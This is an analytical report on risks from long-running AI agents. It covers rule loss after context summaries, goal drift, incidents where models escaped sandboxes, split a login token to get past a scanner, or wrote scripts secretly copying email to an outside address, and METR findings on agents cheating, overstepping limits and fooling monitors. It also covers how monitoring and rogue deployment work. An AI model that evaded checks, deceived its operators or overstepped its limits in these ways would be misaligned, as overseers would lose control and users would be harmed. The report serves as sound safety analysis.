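For 30,000 agents that ran for 90 days without incident, this upper limit is 3 in 2.7 million agent-days, or about 1.1 per million. The company couldn't rule out the hazard in the earlier example, because it would still produce a quarter without incidents about 7% of the time. If the company ran ten times as many agents the next quarter, the first quarter's record would be consistent with up to 30 serious events in the second.

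The limit also assumes that the company would notice every violation. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. A small test of 1,000 runs without a violation shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3% per run, which still allows up to 3,000 violations a day in a service that handles a million runs a day.

All of this assumes that agents act independently, but often they don't. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a situation that leads one of them to break a rule may lead thousands to do the same. Agents that communicate can also recruit one another, as they did on the message board in July.

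Two companies with the same hazard rate could need completely different defences if acts of defiance are clustered at one and independent at the other. If the same 2.7 expected acts in 90 days only ever occurred in outbreaks of 700 agents, the company should expect 0.004 outbreaks. Its chance of having one would be about 0.4%, compared with a 93% chance of at least one act if agents acted independently. The company would probably see no defiance, but any outbreak would involve 700 agents at once.

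Clustering weakens the rule of three even more. In the extreme case, every copy of a model responds the same way to each day's events, and 30,000 agents provide no more evidence than one. The company then has 90 observations instead of 2.7 million, so its upper limit rises to 3/90, or about 3% a day. At that rate, an outbreak in the following 90 days would be about 95% likely. Real fleets fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, since agents work on different tasks but run the same few models. A new model would also need its own record, because the evidence collected so far concerns its predecessor.

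## Does an agent become less obedient the longer it runs?

Late in a run, an agent can break a rule it would have followed at the start. One clear cause found in experiments is that the rule drops out of the text the agent is working from. No experiment has shown an agent gradually turning against its operator, but most of the evidence comes from runs of hours or days, while the popular claim is about months.

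### What can change after deployment

Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so an agent doesn't learn on the job the way an employee does. But the information it reads and the systems it can access do change as it runs.

At each step, the model receives a context, which is text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. When a long run approaches the context's maximum length, the software around the model often replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Some agents also keep notes in files and read them at the start of later jobs. A mistake in a summary or note can therefore affect an agent long after the mistake occurs.

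Agents can also corrupt their own summaries. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in September that, during training, some models had written unauthorised instructions into summaries they would later rely on. OpenAI found 27 summaries in one training run that resembled jailbreaks (text designed to make a model ignore its rules), and at least one bogus instruction changed what an agent did afterwards. A training run can produce a vast number of summaries, so the count of 27 doesn't show how common the problem is.

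Operators can gradually lose control of an agent even if the agent itself doesn't change. As they come to trust it, they may give it wider permissions and check its work less closely. Hindustan Times lists "weakening human monitoring" among the ways a loss of control can build up gradually.

Meeting other agents can change an agent's behaviour much faster. In July, more than half of the agents that Wijk and colleagues counted on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face within a week of the first post.

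An update from the developer is a different kind of change because it replaces the model's weights. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. A customer who had run the same agent for four months might see it start to misbehave the day after such an update. The agent would seem to have become less obedient over time, even though the customer had been using the new model for only a day.

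### When a summary loses the rule

A summary can easily keep the task but omit the limits on it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this omission by running five models through 1,800 simulated jobs at the Chinese technology company Tencent, in areas such as email, procurement and database work.

In one job, an agent had to plan how to return a failed piece of software to an earlier version. Its instructions included a rule not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. The check failed, and the software running the agent then replaced the agent's history with a summary. One version of the summary mentioned the goal, the failed check and the option of directly restoring the earlier version, but not the rule. In its next action, the agent changed the live system without permission. When the summary included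 the rule, the same model asked the person in charge what to do.

The main experiment varied whether the rule was missing, whether the forbidden action was available, and whether the agent was under pressure, such as a tight deadline. Each cell below gives the share of 300 runs in which the agent broke the rule, combining runs with and without pressure.

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
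|---|---:|---:|
| **Rule still in the context** | 0% | 9.3% |
| **Rule missing from the summary** | 0% | 55.0% |

The two zeros follow from the design, because Ying and colleagues counted a violation only if an unauthorised action took effect, which couldn't happen when no such action was available. The informative comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Pressure made less difference, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rule was missing and the forbidden action was available.

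In ten other kinds of job, always under pressure, agents broke the rule in 62% of runs when it was missing and in none of 250 when it was present. The researchers then repeated four of these jobs with a summary that kept the rule and found no violations in 100 runs, compared with 87 in 100 when the summary left it out. They had picked the four jobs with the highest violation rates, so 62% is the fairer estimate of the effect of losing the rule. The comparison is still good evidence that summarising itself is harmless as long as the summary keeps the rule.

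In most of these violations, the agent could no longer see the rule it was breaking, so "disobedience" isn't quite the right word. How models behaved without the rule also varied. In the ten further jobs, hy4-preview overstepped in 30% of runs and minimax-m2.7 in 92%. In one job, after both hy4-preview and deepseek-v4-flash had lost a rule against suspending users' accounts, hy4-preview asked for approval anyway, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts. Forgetting doesn't explain every violation, because in 28 of 300 runs in the main experiment, agents broke a rule they could still see.

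The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so their results don't measure how often real summaries omit one. Even a small risk adds up over a long run. If each summary has a 2% chance of omitting a particular rule, and the agent never sees the original instructions again, there is a 64% chance that the rule is gone after 50 summaries (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Software that adds the original rules to every new summary would remove this cause.

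In this example, the risk depends on the length of a single run. An agent that starts a fresh one-hour job every morning gets its full instructions each time, so after a year it is no more likely to have lost the rule than on its first day. The risk would grow with time in service only for an agent that works continuously or depends on its own notes.

### Does the goal itself drift?

An agent might also remember its instructions and slowly stop following them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested for this in a simulated stock market (*Technical Report*, 2025). For example, they told an agent to manage a portfolio to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news articles and emails that favoured profit, without directly telling it to change its goal. The drift score was the share of its budget the agent put into the right stocks without interference, minus the share it put into them under pressure.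 An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to make money and the messages urged them to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt emphasized that the assigned goal was the agent's only one.

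In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters as a means to its real goal, then switch back to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong ones it already held.

These runs went past 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), about the length of a novel. Length itself didn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. They suspect that agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agents' past replies with random text, and drift increased as they added more. They call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies gibberish can't trade, so it gets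 a high drift score without adopting a new goal.

If agents copy their own past conduct, a long history could make them either more or less obedient. An agent with months of rule-following in its context would have a good pattern to copy. It would be most likely to go wrong when its instructions required something new.

A later paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), used a similar trading simulation and found that recent agents held to their goal well under pressure. But when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. If a company upgrades the model behind a long-running agent and keeps the old notes, the new model might therefore carry on its predecessor's mistakes, even if it would behave well on its own.

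*Drift No More?* (2025) examined long conversations and found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. For example, if each turn adds 2 points of drift and the model corrects a tenth of its accumulated drift, the total stops rising at 20 points, where the additions and corrections are equal. If reminders led the model to correct a fifth each time, drift would level off at 10. An agent that behaved like this would do most of its drifting early, so its third month would be little worse than its second.

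### Do longer runs make errors more purposeful?

An agent that was developing an aim of its own should make errors that point in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure this. If you ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times and it keeps picking the same wrong answer, the error comes from bias. If its answers are scattered, the error comes from variance. The study uses the standard formula

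error = bias² + variance

and defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned, even after controlling for the difficulty of the task. On this evidence, long-running agents are more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while consistent error also grows. If bias² increases from 4 to 6 and variance from 4 to 18, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the consistent part of the error has grown by half. The July attack is also hard to attribute to scattered errors, because hundreds of agents worked on the same forbidden project for days.

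### Two cases at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction.

In one internal test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. In another test, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, and it openly wrote that it did this to get past the scanner.

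OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It says that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but gives no figures. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

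The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, doesn't think monitoring is enough in the long term. He considers models basically misaligned if they will break restrictions to finish an assigned task. The scanner incident supports his view, because the model explained how it was evading the control and so hadn't forgotten it. The GitHub incident is less clear, since the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post. In both incidents, a longer run gave a persistent model more chances to succeed, which would raise the risk over a run even if the model's willingness to follow its rules never changed.

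The other case came from a training run on 17 October, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts that a user asked for a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the software compacted the agent's context into a summary. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address, and in its reasoning it called the recipient "attacker".

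The agent reread the original request and noticed that it had nothing to do with email, but dismissed this as a quirk of the test environment. It never delivered the document, and it told the user in its final message that the email would now also go to a personal mailbox. The scripts never ran, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught this case and eight similar ones in the same training run.

A lost instruction can't explain this, because the correct task was in the agent's summary, and the agent saw it again when it looked the task up. OpenAI suspects the behaviour is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but says it is uncertain. It removed one set of training data that might have contributed, but Cornelißen notes that similar behaviour appeared in models trained without those data.

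### Forgetting, drifting and changing sides

An agent that has forgotten a rule should obey again once it can see the rule. Reminders should also help an agent that has drifted, meaning that it still has its instructions but habit or pressure has changed its behaviour. An agent that has changed its allegiance knows what its operator wants but works towards something else, and will probably keep doing so after a reminder.

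The evidence is strongest for forgetting, because restoring the rule eliminated violations in the ten further jobs that Ying and colleagues tested. Accidental drift also occurs, but clear instructions reduced it considerably, and recent models resist it better unless they inherit it. None of the studies shows a change of allegiance. The model that evaded the scanner knowingly broke a restriction, but it was still trying to complete its assigned task.

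The email agent comes closest, since it abandoned its task and prepared something harmful to the user. But it did tell the user about the extra recipient, though in a misleading way, and there is no sign that it had been working towards this before the compaction. If OpenAI is right about the cause, training put the fault in the weights before the agent started work. These tests also couldn't detect a treacherous turn, in which a model hides its aims until it has a good chance of success.

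No study here followed one agent for months. The software-rollback agent broke its rule on its third action, and the trading agents covered up to 18 simulated years in about a novel's worth of text. The July agents ran for at most a week, about one-thirteenth of a three-month run. OpenAI says long-running models can work for "hours, days, or even weeks", but it hasn't published violation rates by length of run.

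## How fast are agents' abilities and their deployment growing?

Amodei and Christiano based their dates on how quickly new models improve. If they improve fast enough, an agent that could do little damage in spring may have a much more capable successor by autumn, and companies may be running many more copies of it. Researchers often track this improvement with time horizons, which compare models with skilled people.

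### How METR measures ability

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

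The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

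*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models. The last row below is a model METR added in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours |

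The last two figures are much less certain than the others. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" reflects the limit of the test as much as the model's ability.

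The result also depends on how METR scores cheating. Its staff search the runs for reward hacking, review the suspicious ones and rescore them if necessary. In a hypothetical example, a model attempting 16-hour tasks succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats its way to a passing score in 20% and fails in the other 40%. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon below 16 hours, counting it as success gives 60% and a horizon above 16 hours, and discarding the runs with cheating gives 50% and a horizon of exactly 16 hours.

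Counting cheating as failure makes more sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do than for measuring how dangerous it is, because getting around the scoring software takes some of the same skill as getting around other controls.

METR extended its measurements in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

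### Doubling times

If a horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Estimates of the doubling time, d, depend on the period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates are about four months.

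| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 89 days | 2 times | 4 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

A year of growth would raise a 16-hour horizon to about 58 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 270 at the fastest. In 40-hour weeks of expert work, that is about a week and a half at the slowest rate and nearly seven weeks at the fastest. The rates matter less over six months, when the horizon would reach about 30 hours at the slowest and 66 at the fastest.

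For forecasts this short, the larger problem is that nobody knows the starting point precisely. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 13 times the bottom, and a horizon that doubles every four months takes about 15 months to grow that much. Two people who agree about the rate of progress could still differ by more than a year about when models will reach a particular level.

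Equal multiples of time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

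Models crossed the easy stretch too early for it to explain the recent acceleration. On Lee's figures, horizons took 21 months to rise from 4 minutes to 40, or about six months per doubling. Between o1 and GPT-5, the doubling time was under four months. So the doublings came faster in the range where, by Fithian's analysis, they are harder. The acceleration up to GPT-5 looks real on these tasks, but Lee is right that the apparent jump in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

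### What a longer horizon means for control

A horizon measures what a model can do when it tries, not whether it would try to resist its operator.

It is also an imperfect guide to whether resistance would succeed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes several differences between METR's tasks and real work, which METR acknowledges. Software can score every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks limit its resources or penalize mistakes. An agent trying to escape would have people and monitoring software working against it, and one mistake might expose it.

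Witkin concludes that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will pose serious risks. This goes too far, because METR's tasks include hacking and programming, which an escaping agent would need. But he is right that a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks doesn't show that an agent could carry out a rebellion requiring 16 hours of work.

Some differences favour the agents, which can keep trying while operators need to block every attempt. If 700 agents each had a 1% chance of getting through a barrier, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9%, provided nobody stopped them after the first failures. A group of agents can therefore complete tasks well beyond the 50% horizon of any one of them.

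Hacking is the ability that matters most directly here. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and calls them the most capable it has released for such work. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber ability, but the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

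thezvi interprets the results as a moderate gain, though he also sees possible sandbagging in some of the work for the Institute. OpenAI's rating can't settle the matter, since there is no level above Critical for a better hacker to reach.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Agents' abilities would grow even faster if AI did more of the research that improves it, because each model would help produce the next one sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors without human help.

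Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. In more than 90% of the work, AI does large parts of a task under close direction or plays a greater role. Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured.

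The paper's summary presents the 26% as evidence that companies are increasingly handing decisions about safety and deployment to agents. The main text, which is more cautious and more convincing, describes decision-making as the least automated part of the process, with people still setting the overall direction and making the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead.

OpenAI has found signs of research ability in its models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released with a High rating for self-improvement. The tests for this rating include working out why past experiments failed, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips and training a small language model in less time. thezvi calls the improvement on the training-time test a huge jump.

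Older models had done poorly in a similar contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a language model from about 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 per run, Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors cost $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would produce a speedup of about 4%. METR's agents started from a program that experts had already optimised heavily, so a big gain on OpenAI's test doesn't show that newer models would do much better on METR's.

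### METR's findings at Anthropic

These tests measure how well AI does research tasks, but not how much faster a whole company progresses. Anthropic had set itself a threshold for that, which it would reach when AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

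That finding is now out of date. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November. The scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read the private version of the August risk report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

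METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but wouldn't explain why it has lasted.

METR's wider estimate, which allows for more than statistical error, is that progress is 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. But the pace could increase further if Anthropic automates more of its research.

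thezvi accepts that some of the apparent acceleration might also come from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail on Epoch's version of the index. The two companies' latest models are now about level. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the increase. This needn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments, but it makes the 80% figure less certain.

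Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it might help others go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement for an important number.

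The acceleration is also hard to see from outside Anthropic because much of it appears only in the company's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, to METR's 1.9.

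METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimate is close enough to two to make that a fair reading, but the lower end of its range is well below two.

### Why workers can speed up more than the company

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, much more than METR's figures. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. Even if every answer were accurate, the company might progress only twice as fast.

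The reason is that the slowest stages of a process limit its overall speed. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, expresses this as

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI helps with and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would run about twice as fast. Even if AI finished that 55% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.2.

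The easiest way to go faster is then to give AI more of the remaining work. If AI made 90% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole process would be 5.7 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues use this law to explain why companies keep delegating more, and they cite Anthropic's observation that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company could eliminate the waiting by no longer requiring human approval, but that requirement is one of its main protections against a misaligned agent.

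Some of the limits come from computing power rather than people. Running an experiment takes computing time however quickly an agent designs it, and under Amdahl's law that time would count as work that AI hasn't sped up. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view of bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

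### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He compares them with internal records from Google and OpenAI, which show how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores are 41 times as high as Google's figure and 33 times as high as OpenAI's.

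Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to each task, while a company's own researchers already know the code and may finish much sooner. Naam reports estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about three or four times. Benchmarks would still be too optimistic, but much less misleading than his headline figures suggest.

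He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November update on agents in its own research, reports fast progress on longer tasks at lower success rates.

| Estimated human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

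By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding, because agents can improve at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach an 80% success rate.

The averages also combine very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

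Naam's evidence is a strong reason to doubt that AI can already run a laboratory by itself. It is less reassuring about agents that break rules, because an attacker often doesn't need the reliability that an operator does. An employee would soon stop using an agent that failed at two-thirds of half-day tasks, but an agent with the same success rate at breaking out of a sandbox would need only about three attempts on average.

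### How much work agents do inside AI companies

Agents can do damage only where they are deployed, and their use inside the leading companies is growing very quickly. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 for November, an increase of more than 80% if OpenAI measured both the same way.

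Spending has risen too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use reached $23,000, more than double the September figure. One month is too short to establish a trend, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that more agent runtime doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more research. But runtime matters for estimating risk, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. If the risk of an incident per agent workday stayed the same, going from 3.1 agent workdays to 5.7 would raise the expected number of incidents by about 80%.

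Human supervision hasn't grown to match. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the software flags one or two records in a thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore read about one in one to two million. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding agents went to a person for review.

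These proportions may not be as bad as they sound, because reading 50 a week could be enough if the software caught every serious violation and ranked them correctly. But there is little evidence about what the human reviewers catch. Apollo has tested monitoring software at both companies by planting faults in records of agents' work, but neither company has published a similar test of the people who review the flags. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing this by planting flaws and counting how many get past both the software and the reviewers.

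Operators can also take hours to stop an agent after detecting a problem. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An agent can do a lot in that time, though the response was much faster than the 54 days it took after the first escape in May.

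A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people could still read only 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. Companies would presumably reassign staff in an emergency, but agents already produce some work that is too long for anyone to read. For one mathematical result, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents that generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 4,000 years to read it all.

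### What agents have authority to do

The number of agents matters less if they can't do anything important without permission. For now, people at AI companies approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Anthropic is considering formally requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but hasn't said which.

Formal approval may give people little control over a decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent Anthropic trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one of the options they presented to people. The participants chose that option 86% of the time. An agent that prepares the evidence for a decision can therefore influence it heavily without the authority to make it. The 86% figure alone doesn't show the size of that influence, which depends on how often people would have chosen the same option with neutral advice.

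Customers usually get a more restricted agent than the developer's own staff do. For example, OpenAI planned to limit the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests to a small group of approved users at launch. Internal research agents may need access to experiments, training data and the code for future models. According to OpenAI's system card, such an agent might corrupt research that later decisions rely on, or use stolen credentials or model weights to run without authorisation.

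### When the deployment clock starts

An agent's deployment can begin with internal use, months before the model's release. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. When METR interviewed employees, they were already using such models for research. If a company finished a model in July, started using it immediately and released it in December, the agent would already have been in use for five months when customers got access.

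The delay also makes public measurements of ability out of date. METR's chart of time horizons includes only public models. If time horizons double every four months, a company whose internal models are four months ahead of its public ones has agents with twice the horizon shown on the chart. Some of Amodei's window of six to twelve months may therefore already have passed inside the companies.

Early internal use can also make it hard to tell which model caused a failure. Suppose an internal agent tampers with its successor's training data in March, and the successor harms a customer in September, a week after release. To the customer, the successor would seem to have turned within days of deployment, but the cause would be tampering six months earlier by an agent that might never have been released.

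## Could agents that had turned keep themselves running?

Agents can break out of a test and still be easy to stop. In July, agents took control of machines at two companies, but the agents themselves still ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. A single security gap may be enough for agents to start a revolt, but they would need much more to keep running once the revolt was discovered.

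To keep running against its operator's wishes, an agent would need computing power, which it would have to steal or find the money to rent. It would also need a model to run on. It could keep using the developer's copy, which the developer can switch off, or it could take a copy of the weights. It would then have to hide, or recover each time somebody tried to shut it down. The better it was at one, the less it would need the other, since people won't try to shut down an agent they haven't noticed.

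### What METR found inside four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents that had turned could keep themselves running inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how fast those models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

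METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start what it calls a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when the task was hard enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

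The most likely reason for a rogue deployment was to get more computing power to finish a job. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a particular older model, but its account was out of credit. It noticed that the scorer checked only the output, so it used a free model it found online instead. An agent with this motive has no obvious reason to keep a secret deployment running after the job is done.

On opportunity, METR found that monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but had gaps. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude, and he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Unlike a model, he had the advantage that no monitor read his notes, and METR says that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had. The companies' best models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so an agent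 would probably have to plan a revolt in text that a monitor can read.

Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take so many actions to achieve anything. For example, if each action had an independent 1% chance of exposing the agent, it would have a 63% chance of being caught within 100 actions and a 95% chance within 300.

Agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they were working for, set up machines and hide this from casual oversight. They were much worse at planning. Rein wrote 16 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that wouldn't, and the company's best internal models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. In practice, agents also disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

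METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This conclusion is reassuring only if the company investigates. The July attack is consistent with it, since OpenAI's staff didn't know about the attack while it was happening. But the attack shows how much agents can do before anyone starts looking.

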